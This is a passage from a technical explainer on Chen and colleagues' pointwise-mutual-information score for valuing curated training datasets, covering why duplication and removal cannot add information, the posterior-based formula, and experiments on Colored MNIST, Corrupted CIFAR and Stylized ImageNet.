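The distinction matters when D does not contain the feature. Chen and colleagues define a training example as a label y with essential features z, and the curator chooses copies by a non-essential feature z_N that is not part of the example. For instance, a hospital might keep X-rays and diagnoses in one file and scanner serial numbers in another. A curator who selects X-rays by serial number is using data from outside D, and the question is whether this adds information about θ.

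*D-separation* is a method for telling from the arrows in a graphical model whether two quantities are independent, given a set of known ones. They are independent if every path between them is blocked. A known quantity blocks a path if it is an intermediate step (a → m → b) or a common cause (a ← m → b). A common effect (a → m ← b) blocks the path unless it or something downstream of it is known. For example, rain may be unrelated to whether a sprinkler was on, but if we know the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

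In the model for the digits, colour can be correlated with shape, so there is a path from the rule to the colour:

θ → y ← z → z_N

The label y is a common effect of θ and the shape z, so conditioning on the labels in the training set opens the path between θ and z. The training set also includes the shapes, and conditioning on them blocks the path before it reaches the colours. The colours are therefore independent of θ given the shapes and labels. The number of copies depends only on the colours and D, so the chain θ → D → f(A, D) holds.

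Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion and exposes an assumption:

p(θ | z, y, z_N) ∝ p(θ) × p(z | θ) × p(z_N | z, θ) × p(y | z, z_N, θ)

The last factor does not depend on z_N, by the definition of a non-essential feature. The third factor, p(z_N | z, θ), must also not depend on θ. This follows from the diagram, which has no arrow from θ to z_N, rather than from the definition.

The assumption is safe when an experimenter assigns the colours in a fixed ratio, but it could fail in collected data. Suppose a model uses patients' contacts to predict who will catch an infection, and part of θ is how contagious the infection is. Doctors who know how contagious it is hand out more red wristbands when it is very contagious. A patient's wristband adds nothing to the prediction once θ and the patient's contacts are known, but a ward full of red wristbands is evidence about θ for someone still trying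 to learn it. A curator who selects by wristband could pass some of that evidence on to the model.

### Why the score can still rise

The loss in Blackwell's theorem can be any function of the model and θ, including the error rate on images with the test set's group mix. The best use of D is therefore at least as good as the best use of f(D) by that measure too, so we can't explain the higher test score by saying that the theorem applies only to some ideal distribution.

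The experiments train the same logistic regression on both datasets, so they don't compare the best use of each. The regression minimises its loss as if future images will come in the same proportions as the training images. It has no separate input for the test mix, so reweighting supplies that mix through the training data.

A developer who knows the mix could leave D unchanged and weight the groups in the loss, which gives the same classifier as duplication. They might do better by adjusting the classifier's output instead. In the original training set for Corrupted CIFAR, the distortion is unrelated to the label, so they could train on all 120 photographs and then add or subtract ln 3 from the log-odds for each new image, depending on its distortion. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, this rule scored 87.3 percent on the matched test set. It does not reduce the effective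 sample size to 96 or 80.

An edited dataset therefore contains the information in D plus the group mix of the test set. Knowing that mix can be useful, but it concerns which images will appear and has no bearing on which label belongs to which shape.

A developer could object, with some justification, that a theorem about the best possible use of a dataset is irrelevant because nobody has the best possible learner. Centring the digits or rescaling the pixel values also adds no information, yet it can improve an ordinary classifier on every test set. Blackwell's order doesn't measure how convenient a dataset is, and a team with one learner and one known target may reasonably care about convenience.

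The order matters more when other people will use the dataset for other purposes. If a second user's images have the reversed mix of 3:1:1:3, that user could get 80 matching photographs by removing some from the original 120 in Corrupted CIFAR, but only about 27 by removing some from the 80 that the first curator kept.

### Copies can be undone and deletions cannot

Chen and colleagues put duplication and removal in the same category. The chain holds for both, but the two operations can lose quite different amounts of information.

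Anyone can reverse duplication if the copies are recognisable. Two separate scans of handwritten digits almost never match in every pixel, so dropping exact repeats recovers the original set of images. This gives a second chain, θ → f(D) → D. With a chain in each direction, each dataset is at least as informative as the other, so they are equally informative.

Copies are harder to recognise when examples are short and coarse. In a table with three yes-or-no columns, for example, genuine observations will often be identical. If a curator triples every row in a group and the user knows this, no information is lost, because the user can divide the counts by three. If the curator instead copies a random part of the group and keeps no record, the user cannot tell how many observations there were originally, and some information may be lost.

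Removing images is different because the remaining images don't determine the missing ones. It is harmless only if the deleted images contain no information about θ that the rest lack, which is unlikely with 120 images and a classifier with 513 coefficients.

In the May 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues expected the duplicated data to receive a lower information score than the unedited data, and it did. But the copied photographs are recognisable, so by this equality the true mutual information should not have changed. The drop must come from the statistical model used to calculate the score, which treats each row as a separate observation. This is the same mistake as in the third row of the table above.

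### When the target mix comes from the test set

Since nobody observes θ, Chen and colleagues estimate how much information the training data carries about a test set T instead. For this they need a second Markov chain, T → D → f(D), which would guarantee that I(T; f(D)) ≤ I(T; D). They derive it from the first chain, starting with

p(T, f(D) | D) = ∫ p(T | f(D), θ, D) × p(f(D) | θ, D) × p(θ | D) dθ

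We can replace the second factor with p(f(D) | D), from the original chain, and the first with p(T | θ). This leaves p(f(D) | D) × p(T | D), so the edited dataset and the test set are independent given D.

Replacing the first factor requires two assumptions. D and T must be independent samples given θ, and the edited dataset must carry no information about T beyond what θ and D provide. The second assumption holds if the target mix is a constant that the curator knew in advance, but it can fail if the curator gets the mix by counting the images in T.

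Suppose each of 160 test images is blue with probability one half. The number of blue images varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 6. A curator counts 92 blue images in one sample, T, and edits the training set D to be 57.5 percent blue. Anyone who knows the method can now infer the share of blue images in T from the edited training set, which was impossible with D alone. The edited data could then carry more information about T than D does, but it is no more informative about digits.

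Counting by label as well as colour can break the first chain too. If θ affects how often each label occurs, the share of 1s in the test set is evidence about θ, and the edited training set then contains that evidence too. Counting by colour alone avoids this as long as θ doesn't affect the colours.

In the experiments, Chen and colleagues fixed the group sizes of the test sets by design, so the target was a constant and the derivation holds. The later version of the paper describes the removal decision more loosely, as "conditioned solely on the distributional statistics of (D,T)". That description also fits a curator who has only a sample and has to count the groups in it. Those counts would leak little information, since the shares of four groups amount to three independent numbers, but the inequality would no longer be guaranteed.

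### What counts as strategic

Despite the word "strategic", the definition covers every rule for selecting or copying examples that uses D alone, including ones that nobody would consider manipulation. For example, sorting the rows satisfies it, and so does leaving the dataset unchanged, because θ → D → D is a Markov chain.

Deduplication is also strategic under the definition if a program finds the repeats by comparing the rows of D with each other. So a curator who duplicates images and a second curator who removes the duplicates are both strategic, although the second has only restored the original. Chen and colleagues cite research in which removing repeated text made training more efficient and protected privacy without hurting performance. Calling a method strategic means only that it adds no information about θ. The method could still lose information, and the term doesn't imply that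 the curator meant to mislead anyone.

A developer can also add examples strategically, such as by training a model on D and adding the model's output to D. These new examples depend on θ only through D. Chen and colleagues connect this case with model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 as the deterioration of models trained on earlier models' output. If the synthetic examples come from a source with information beyond D, or if an independent check filters them, they can add new information and the chain may no longer hold.

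The non-strategic method in the experiments is label-noise filtering. The researchers flip some labels, keep a record of which ones, and then delete those examples. This record is the additional information A. It can't be computed from D, and it is informative about θ because it shows which labels to trust.

In the example of the unfamiliar symbol, a perfect filter would leave at least one label 99.9 percent of the time, and every label left would be correct. The learner would be right 99.95 percent of the time, up from 97.2 percent, despite having fewer images. Because there are only two possible labels, the curator could make even better use of the record by switching each wrong label to the other one and keeping the image.

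Outside information doesn't guarantee an improvement. A curator who used the same record to delete the correct labels would also break the chain, so the method would not count as strategic under the definition. In the example, that curator would end up with an empty dataset 73 percent of the time.

Most teams have no record of which labels are wrong, so they have to guess. A common approach is to drop any image whose label disagrees with those of the most similar images. If the filter measures similarity using D alone, it is strategic under the definition, even though it targets the same errors as the perfect filter and may remove many of them. If it uses a network trained on millions of other photographs, the selection also depends on information from those photographs, and the chain can fail.

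## Scoring a dataset by mutual information instead of accuracy

Chen and colleagues propose to keep the test set but use it differently. Instead of counting how many test labels a trained classifier gets right, they measure how much more probable the test data become once a statistical model has been fitted to the training data. The score is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two datasets:

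PMI(D, T) = log [p(T | D) / p(T)]

Here p(T) is the probability the model gives the whole test set before any training, and p(T | D) is the probability it gives the test set after training on D. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A score of 0.69 nats means training on D doubled the probability of the test set. A score of zero means training made no difference, and a negative score means it made the test set less probable.

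"Pointwise" means that the score is for a single pair of datasets. Its average over all the pairs that could have arisen is the mutual information I(D; T), which no strategic edit can raise, by the data processing inequality. Chen and colleagues call a score *strategy-proof* if no strategic method scores higher than leaving the data alone. They also require that the score not be constant, because otherwise a score that gives every dataset zero would qualify.

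### A formula without the integral

The difficulty is computing p(T | D). A Bayesian model doesn't settle on one classifier. It keeps a *posterior*, a probability distribution over all possible parameter values given the data, and p(T | D) is an average over that distribution. For the distorted photographs, this means an integral over 513 coefficients, which has no exact solution for logistic regression. Kong and Schoenebeck had written the PMI in terms of posteriors in 2018, but their formula still contained an integral. The new one does not:

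PMI(D, T) = log [ p(η | D) p(η | T) / ( p(η) p(η | D, T) ) ]

The symbol η (eta) stands for any single value of the parameters. The formula follows from using Bayes' rule three times:

p(η | D) = p(D | η) p(η) / p(D)

p(η | T) = p(T | η) p(η) / p(T)

p(η | D, T) = p(D | η) p(T | η) p(η) / p(D, T)

The third line uses the assumption that the two datasets are independent given the parameters. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third and by p(η) cancels every term that contains η. This leaves p(D, T) / (p(D) p(T)), which equals p(T | D) / p(T) for any choice of η.

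As a small example of the formula, let θ be a single unknown number with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Each data point is a reading of θ with normal noise of variance 1. The training set has four readings that average 1, and the test set has one reading, equal to 1. After n readings, the posterior has variance 1/(n + 1), and its mean is the sum of the readings divided by n + 1.

| Distribution of θ | Mean | Variance | Density at η = 0 |
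|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 1 | 0.3989 |
| Given the training set | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1801 |
| Given the test reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4394 |
| Given both | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.1217 |

The ratio is (0.1801 × 0.4394) / (0.3989 × 0.1217) = 1.63, so the training set made the test reading 1.63 times as probable. The PMI is ln 1.63 = 0.489 nats.

The score also equals a gain in confidence minus a penalty for disagreement. The gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the posterior given both datasets and the prior. The penalty is the sum of the divergences between that joint posterior and the posterior given each dataset alone. In the example, the score is 0.8264 − 0.0106 − 0.3271 = 0.4887. A dataset therefore scores badly if it makes the model very confident in a value that the test data contradict.

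### What copying and deleting do to the average

These figures are for one pair of datasets. Averaging over every θ and every set of readings that the model could produce gives the following scores:

| Training data | Average score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Four readings | 0.255 |
| Each reading copied once, copies treated as independent | 0.249 |
| Two of the four readings deleted | 0.203 |

For n genuine readings, the average is ½ ln [2 / (1 + 1/(n + 1))]. The numerator, 2, is the variance of the test reading before training. The denominator is its variance after training, which is 1.2 with four readings and 1.333 with two.

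Copying lowers the score by making the model overconfident. A model that counts eight readings predicts the test reading with a variance of 1.111, but the mean squared error of its prediction is 1.210. The average score is ½ ln(2/1.111) − 1.210/(2 × 1.111) + ½ = 0.249.

Chen and colleagues describe their algorithm as an unbiased estimator of I(f(D); T), but this is true only if the posteriors account for how the curator made the edited dataset. A model that treats copies as new observations does not account for this. Recognisable copies lose no information, so the model's result is not quite I(f(D); T).

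The average matters because copying can raise the PMI on a single pair. When the four readings average 1 and the test reading is also 1, copying raises the PMI from 0.489 to 0.538. If the test reading is −1 instead, copying lowers the PMI from −0.845 to −1.062. A buyer who scores a dataset on one pair could therefore reward the copies by chance.

### The logarithm and the need for test data

Copying incurs a penalty on average because the logarithmic scoring rule, which statisticians use to grade forecasts, is *proper*. A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a number based on the stated probabilities and the outcome. It is proper if, on average, forecasters can do no better than state the probabilities they believe.

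Suppose the chance of rain is 70 percent. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Stating 70 percent gives an average score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611, while stating 90 percent gives −0.765. Accuracy would score the two forecasts the same, because it only counts whether the outcome forecast as more likely occurred.

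If the true distribution is p, the average loss from forecasting q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative. A training set amounts to a forecast of the test set. If the model is right, the unedited D gives the best possible forecast from D. A strategic edit adds no information, so its forecast cannot score higher on average. This argument covers both miscounted copies and lost information.

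The example also shows why the test set has to be real. Scoring a dataset by how far it moves the posterior from the prior requires no test data, but it rewards fabrication. Honest readings would earn 0.805 nats on average, while a seller who replaced them with four invented readings of 10 would earn 32.4, and larger inventions would earn more. Under the PMI score, the same fake dataset would average −26.7, because it would lead the model to expect test readings near 8, and the true ones would almost never be there. Chen and colleagues compare scoring without test data to grading a forecaster on outcomes drawn from the forecast itself, which always favours the most confident forecast.

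*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about other scores that don't use validation data. One of them, information gain, can depend only on the inputs, not the observed outcomes, so a seller can raise it by duplicating points. Duplicating the four readings would raise the gain from ½ ln 5 = 0.805 to ½ ln 9 = 1.099 nats.

### The algorithm for images

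To score a curation method on photographs, Chen and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Sample k pairs of training and test sets, and apply the curation method to each training set.
2. Convert every photograph into a list of numbers with a pre-trained network. For the coloured digits, logistic regression works on the images directly.
3. Fit a Bayesian logistic regression to each curated training set and another to each test set, and obtain the posterior given both.
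4. Put the posteriors into the formula for each pair, and average the k results.

The exact posterior of a logistic regression has no simple form, so in step 3 Chen and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution. Its mean μ is the set of coefficients that ordinary training with L2 regularisation would find. Its spread comes from the curvature of the training loss at μ. A sharply curved loss means that the data leave little uncertainty about the coefficients, so the distribution is narrow. The regularisation setting C is the variance of the prior, so a weak penalty corresponds to a broad prior.

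With normal distributions, there is no need to train a third model on the combined data. If Σ_a and Σ_b are the covariance matrices of the two posteriors and Σ₀ is that of the prior, the posterior given both datasets has

Σ_ab⁻¹ = Σ_a⁻¹ + Σ_b⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹

The subtraction keeps the prior from being counted twice, since each posterior already includes it. For the readings, this gives 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, the inverse of the variance 1/6. A provider who cannot share a private dataset could send only the mean and covariance of its posterior, and the buyer could still compute the score.

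Logistic regression models the labels given the images, not the images themselves. The method therefore doesn't assume that the training and test images come from the same distribution, which matters when their colours differ.

The expected squared error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy does not depend explicitly on the number of dimensions, whereas it does in the published bound for MINE, which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information. But the result assumes the individual scores are bounded, and in practice scores can spread more widely as datasets grow.

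### Checking the estimator against known answers

Nobody knows the true mutual information between two ordinary image collections, so Chen and colleagues built pairs for which they could calculate it. They first drew two linked numbers, the shares of label 0 in the training set and in the test set, each either low (10 to 40 percent) or high (60 to 90 percent). If the shares are always both low or both high, the mutual information is 1 bit, because whether one is low or high determines whether the other is. It falls to half a bit if they match about 89 percent of the time, and to zero if they match half the time.

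They then filled each dataset with randomly chosen images to match its share. A small sample might not show whether the share was low or high, so they set the last label to make the number of 1s odd for one and even for the other. Each dataset therefore determines its share exactly, and the mutual information between the datasets equals that between the two shares.

They did this for eleven levels of mutual information, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and averaged the PMI over 2,000 pairs. The rank correlation between the estimated and true orderings, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.967 for Colored MNIST, 0.976 for CIFAR and 0.972 for ImageNet. With eleven levels, 0.967 corresponds to three or four swaps between neighbours. MINE's correlations were only 0.28 to 0.35, which a random ordering would reach about one time in six. For Colored MNIST and CIFAR, every PMI correlation stayed above 0.95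 when they changed C or used 50 images per dataset instead of 100.

The May 2025 version compared the PMI formula with Monte Carlo integration, which approximates p(T | D) by sampling parameters from the posterior. The test used ten levels of mutual information, which form 45 pairs. The formula put one or two pairs in the wrong order, and Monte Carlo put nine in the wrong order. The formula took about 75 minutes, and Monte Carlo took more than 12 hours.

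This is good evidence that the score can detect dependence between datasets that a general-purpose estimator misses, but weaker evidence about reweighting. In every pair, only the label shares link the two datasets, and the rule that separates a 0 from a 1 never varies. Reweighting the coloured digits to a 1:3:3:1 mix instead changes the colours and keeps the label shares fixed. The check also tests only the order of the estimates, not their size.

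### Limits of the score

Chen and colleagues report that the score can fail when datasets are too small to train a useful model, or so large that samples from the same source overlap, which breaks the independence assumption. Overlap inflates the score. In the readings example, if the test reading were also one of the four training readings, the average would be 0.422 nats instead of 0.255, even though the training set would be no more informative about θ.

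The absolute values depend heavily on the prior, though the ranking held up in their tests. The same thing happens if the readings come from the original process but the model uses a prior variance of 100:

| Training data | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four readings | 0.255 | 1.706 |
| Each reading copied once | 0.249 | 1.703 |
| Two readings deleted | 0.203 | 1.616 |

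The order stays the same, but the score for the same four readings is almost seven times as large. A price per nat would be meaningless unless the buyer and seller had agreed on a prior.

Chen and colleagues have also tried only logistic regression, and leave open whether more advanced Bayesian neural networks would improve the estimates. The choice of model matters because the guarantee assumes that the Bayesian model describes the data adequately. Deduplication is a simple counterexample when it does not. Suppose the original file lists every reading twice. Deleting the repeats is a strategic edit, yet it raises the score from 0.249 to 0.255 because it removes a mismatch between the model and the original data.

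A mismatch between training and test data can have a much larger effect. Suppose two of the four training readings come from an instrument that reads 1 unit too high, and two from one that reads 1 unit too low. The test reading comes from the high instrument, and the model doesn't account for the instruments. With all four training readings, the average score is 0.089. Deleting the two from the low instrument to match the test set raises it to 0.411. Someone who knew about the instruments would want all four readings, but deleting two raises the score, just as it might raise test accuracy.

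A logistic regression that identifies shapes imperfectly is also a simplified model, so the theorem alone is not enough to predict how matching the colours of real images will affect the score. That effect has to be measured experimentally.

### Other scores from 2025 and 2026

Some recent scores compare the data directly, without a Bayesian model. *KAIROS* (2025) values a training point by how much a little extra weight on it would change the distance between the training data and a clean validation set. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of many functions of the data. The score suits a buyer who wants to find corrupted examples. But if the validation set has an unusual mix of colours and the distance is sensitive to colour, the score should reward images from under-represented groups for bringing the two sets closer together, which is what the PMI score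 was meant to discourage.

*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) looks for a substitute for training that takes less computing. One candidate is a facility location function, which scores a selection highly if every image in the pool has a close match among the selected ones. The study compares this score with test performance on ImageNet after full training, using training sets with the same balance of classes as the test set. Because the study still judges the score by test performance, a good match would show that the score saves computing, but not that it avoids the problem with accuracy.

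Most work on data valuation assigns a value to each example rather than to the whole dataset. *Semivalues*, which include the popular Data Shapley method, average how much an example adds to many subsets of the data. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) criticizes all such methods. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) argue more narrowly that the values depend on which measure of success the practitioner chooses, and that several may be equally defensible. They propose a way to measure how much the results would shift under a different choice. Replacing accuracy with PMI would not remove the dependence on that choice.

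Giving each example a fixed value has another problem, which *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) works out for data in clusters. If one example is enough to cover a cluster, the first is worth the full amount and every later one is worth nothing, so no fixed value is right in both cases. The effect is weaker for the readings, where the first adds 0.144 nats, the second 0.059 and the fourth 0.020, although all four are equally good measurements. A score for the whole set accounts for this decline automatically.

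The same issue arises between datasets. In *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026) criticise a method that scores each candidate dataset by how closely its training gradients resemble those of the target task, then adds up the scores. Adding the scores assumes that the candidates are independent, and the paper gives mathematics and coding data as a case where they are not. Its proposed method accounts for the relationships between candidates.

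Mutual information can also be measured within a single dataset rather than between two. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) scores recorded demonstrations by the mutual information between the robot's states and its actions. It first compresses both with neural networks, then compares several estimators, including MINE. The score doesn't require a test set because it measures how closely actions follow from states within the recordings.

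## Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR: how they are built and what the experiments found

To measure the effect of reweighting, experimenters need images with a feature that is irrelevant to the label, and must be able to control how often that feature appears with each label. Ordinary photo collections rarely include records of background, lighting or camera, so experimenters usually add the feature to a clean public dataset.

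### Colouring handwritten digits

MNIST consists of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, so it has no existing colours to interfere with added ones. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) assigned each of the ten digits its own colour. They coloured the digit in each training image by sampling from a normal distribution centred on its assigned colour. The variance, which they set between 0.02 and 0.05, controls how strongly colour is linked to digit. At 0.02, all the 3s have nearly the same colour, while at 0.05 the colours of different digits overlap more. For test images, they centred the distribution on one of the ten colours at random, so colour did not help identify the digit.

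Kim and colleagues describe this design in terms of mutual information:

I(colour; label) in training ≫ I(colour; label) in testing ≈ 0

With ten equally common digits, the training value can be at most 3.3 bits, which it would reach if colour always identified the digit. The experiments also used photographs of dogs and cats, sorted by the animal's colour. One training set had 10,047 images of bright dogs and dark cats, and the other had 6,738 images of dark dogs and bright cats.

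Later researchers replaced the variance with a percentage. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an image *bias-aligned* if a rule based only on the planted feature would classify it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* otherwise. Its training sets were 95, 98, 99 or 99.5 percent bias-aligned. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used the same levels, expressed as 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 percent bias-conflicting.

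Chen and colleagues cite a version of Colored MNIST with only two labels and two colours, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019). The experimenters label digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flip a random quarter of the labels. They colour each image red if its resulting label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in a second and 0.9 in the test set.

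With these settings, no rule based on shape can be right more than about 75 percent of the time. A rule based on colour alone is right for an average of 85 percent of the images in the two training sets, but only 10 percent of the test images. A network trained in the standard way scored 87.4 percent on the training data and 17.1 percent on the test set, far worse than guessing. A network given greyscale images scored 73.0 percent on the test set.

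In this version, colour does not meet the definition of a non-essential feature. The experimenters choose the colour after flipping some of the labels, so it helps show which labels they flipped. In the first training set, a digit from 5 to 9 has a 75 percent chance of having label 1. That chance rises to 92 percent if the digit is red and falls to 43 percent if it is green. Even someone who knew the rule and could see the shape perfectly would predict the label more accurately by also using the colour.

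*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a variant that avoids this problem. The experimenters give each image a random colour. For the first training set, they keep the image with probability 0.9 if the colour matches the label and 0.1 if it doesn't. For the test set, they swap these probabilities. The link between colour and label comes entirely from which images they keep, as when a curator removes images by group.

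### Distorting photographs and changing their style

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, automobiles and several animals. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a set of standard corruptions, such as frost, brightness and contrast, for testing classifiers on degraded images. To make Corrupted CIFAR-10, Nam and colleagues paired each class with one corruption, and built two versions using different sets of ten corruptions. Lee and colleagues instead drew ten corruptions at random from a list of twenty.

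Nam and colleagues tested their classifiers on an *unbiased* test set, with the same number of images for every combination of label and planted feature. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network. The Corrupted CIFAR-10 figures are for the first of their two versions of that dataset.

| Bias-aligned share of the training set | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No link between feature and label | 96.4% | 80.0% |
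| 95% | 77.6% | 45.2% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 30.2% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 17.9% |

These losses in accuracy depend on which feature is easier to learn. When Nam and colleagues swapped the roles, training the network to classify colour with the digit as the misleading feature, accuracy was 99.97 percent, compared with 100 percent after training without the link between colour and digit. The network learned colour so easily that it did not rely on the digit.

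Lee and colleagues used both datasets to compare repeating the same images with using a larger number of different ones. Their training pools contained either 1 or 5 percent bias-conflicting images. The network trained on batches of 256 images, of which either about 1 percent or half were bias-conflicting.

| Bias-conflicting share of the pool | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
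|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |

Repeating the scarce images more often raised accuracy on the unbiased test set by 17 points for the digits and 9 for the photographs. Using five times as many distinct scarce images, without extra repetition, raised it by 28 and 13 points. The 78.0 percent figure for the digits had a standard deviation of 6 points over three trials, but distinct images also helped more than repetition on the photographs, where results varied much less. This fits the argument that copies add no new information. Copies still improved accuracy on a test set where the feature was useless because here they weakened a misleading link in the training data.

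Stylized ImageNet comes from research by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who found that standard image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. They redrew photographs in the styles of paintings, which replaced the original texture but left the outlines largely intact, so a classifier trained on the new images has to rely more on shape.

### The two-class versions for reweighting

Chen and colleagues reduce each dataset to four groups, as in the earlier examples, each pairing one of two labels with one of two colours, distortions or artistic styles. In their Colored MNIST, the background is coloured instead of the digit.

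Chen and colleagues start with a balanced training set and a test set in which a non-essential feature is linked to the label. Their curator then edits the training set to create the same link there. The feature carries 0.19 bits of information about the label with a 1:3:3:1 test mix and 0.08 bits with a 1:2:2:1 mix. This setup reverses the usual one. Kim and colleagues, for example, plant a link in the training data and remove it from the test data to see whether a classifier can avoid relying on it.

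The digit classifier is well suited to using the background colour. It is a logistic regression with no constant term, so the coefficients on the background pixels have to help set the threshold separating 0 from 1. Blue and green backgrounds appear in different colour channels, so the classifier can have one threshold for blue images and another for green ones. The classifier in the earlier worked example used its extra feature in the same way.

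Essential and non-essential features are less cleanly separated in the photographs. Lowering the contrast can hide part of an airplane's outline, so the distortion may affect how much of the essential feature is visible. The problem is more obvious with the styles, because style transfer replaces much of a cat's texture, which Chen and colleagues count as essential along with its shape. Each distortion or style appears in half of the training images and half of the test images, so the edits do not make the test easier simply by giving it clearer images.

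### How the experiments ran

Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of training and test sets for each value of the regularisation setting C. For each pair, they trained a logistic regression before and after an edit and recorded the changes in test accuracy and PMI score. They averaged the changes across pairs, then repeated the process 10 times to see how much the averages varied.

The experiments tested three edits to the data: duplication, removal and label-noise filtering. Filtering was expected to raise the PMI score relative to the unedited data, and the other two to lower it. The Stylized ImageNet experiment used 12 repetitions of 200 pairs and didn't test duplication.

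The figures below are for C = 200 on Colored MNIST and C = 50,000 on Corrupted CIFAR. The Stylized ImageNet figures are for sets of 480 images and come from the later version of the paper. All duplication figures come from the May 2025 version. The first column shows the mix that duplication and removal were meant to match.

| Dataset and target mix | Edit | Change in PMI score (nats) | Change in accuracy (points) |
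|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1:2:2:1 | Filtering | +13.59 | +0.31 |
| | Duplication | −2.59 | +1.43 |
| | Removal | −13.96 | +0.54 |
| Colored MNIST, 1:3:3:1 | Filtering | +11.93 | +0.09 |
| | Duplication | −1.76 | +0.97 |
| | Removal | −14.19 | +0.67 |
| Corrupted CIFAR, 1:2:2:1 | Filtering | +1.53 | +7.29 |
| | Duplication | −0.90 | +0.58 |
| | Removal | −4.68 | +0.82 |
| Corrupted CIFAR, 1:3:3:1 | Filtering | +1.83 | +7.26 |
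| | Duplication | −0.58 | +0.86 |
| | Removal | −7.84 | +1.86 |
| Stylized ImageNet, 1:3:3:1 | Filtering | +20.95 | +2.74 |
| | Removal | −2.75 | +1.00 |

All three edits raised accuracy in every case, while the PMI score rose after filtering and fell after the other two. The Corrupted CIFAR test set with the 1:3:3:1 mix has 160 photographs. The model classified about three more of them correctly after removal, one or two more after duplication, and about twelve more after filtering. The PMI score is logarithmic, and its changes mean that removal made the test labels about 2,500 times less probable on average, while filtering made them about six times more probable.

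The accuracy figures suggest that wrong labels do more damage to photographs than to digits, probably because the photograph classifier has more coefficients than training examples and can fit each wrong label exactly. The PMI changes in the table are not evidence against this, because their sizes are not comparable between datasets. The classifiers have different numbers of coefficients, and C, which also sets the prior, is 250 times as large for the photographs as for the digits.

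### Where accuracy picks the wrong edit

Accuracy is not a strategy-proof score on any of the three datasets, because duplication or removal scores higher than leaving the data alone. The practical harm differs by dataset. On Corrupted CIFAR, filtering still scores far higher than the other two edits, so a team that tried all three and kept the best would choose the right one. Accuracy would mislead the team only if filtering were not an option or if the team applied every edit that raised accuracy.

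On Colored MNIST the same team would choose wrongly. The headline figures, at C = 200, put both duplication and removal ahead of filtering. The advantage of removal depends on the regularisation, though, as the accuracy gains for the 1:3:3:1 mix show:

| C | Filtering | Duplication | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.92 | +4.50 | +0.41 |
| 20 | +0.74 | +2.95 | +0.19 |
| 50 | +1.29 | +3.21 | +0.21 |
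| 100 | +0.20 | +1.61 | +0.20 |
| 200 | +0.09 | +0.97 | +0.67 |

Removal beats filtering only at C = 200 here, and only at C = 100 and C = 200 with the 1:2:2:1 mix. Duplication beats filtering at every setting, by 0.88 to 3.58 points, so it is the clearest case of the wrong edit giving higher accuracy. The later version of the paper leaves duplication out.

The table also strengthens the earlier suspicion that duplication helps partly by weakening the penalty on large coefficients. Removal has the same target mix, but its gain does not shrink as C rises, so the mix alone is unlikely to explain duplication's large gains at low C.

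The evidence that the mix matters is stronger for removal on the photographs. At C = 50,000, the accuracy gain rose from 0.82 points with the 1:2:2:1 mix to 1.86 points with the more lopsided 1:3:3:1 mix, although matching the second mix means discarding more photographs. In the earlier worked example, the gains were 1.4 and 3.2 points before allowing for the smaller sample. The measured gains are smaller, as expected when the curator discards data, but both pairs grow by a factor of about 2.3. At other values of C, the measured gain grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, so the close match at C = 50,000 is partly luck.

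### Larger samples of stylised images

For Stylized ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used training and test sets of equal size and varied that size. Removal deleted a third of the training images to reach the 1:3:3:1 mix.

| Images in each set | Filtering: PMI | Filtering: accuracy | Removal: PMI | Removal: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +1.32 | +4.29 | −1.20 | +1.85 |
| 160 | +4.68 | +4.07 | −1.55 | +1.67 |
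| 240 | +7.67 | +4.31 | −1.91 | +1.45 |
| 320 | +13.33 | +2.80 | −2.27 | +1.19 |
| 400 | +17.17 | +2.82 | −2.51 | +1.08 |
| 480 | +20.95 | +2.74 | −2.75 | +1.00 |

The accuracy gain from removal falls by almost half as the sets grow from 80 to 480 images. With more training images, a classifier can recognise cats and dogs better, so it makes fewer errors that the artistic style could correct. If this trend continued, the inflation would be small in a dataset of ordinary size, at least for a mix like this one, but Chen and colleagues didn't test larger sets.

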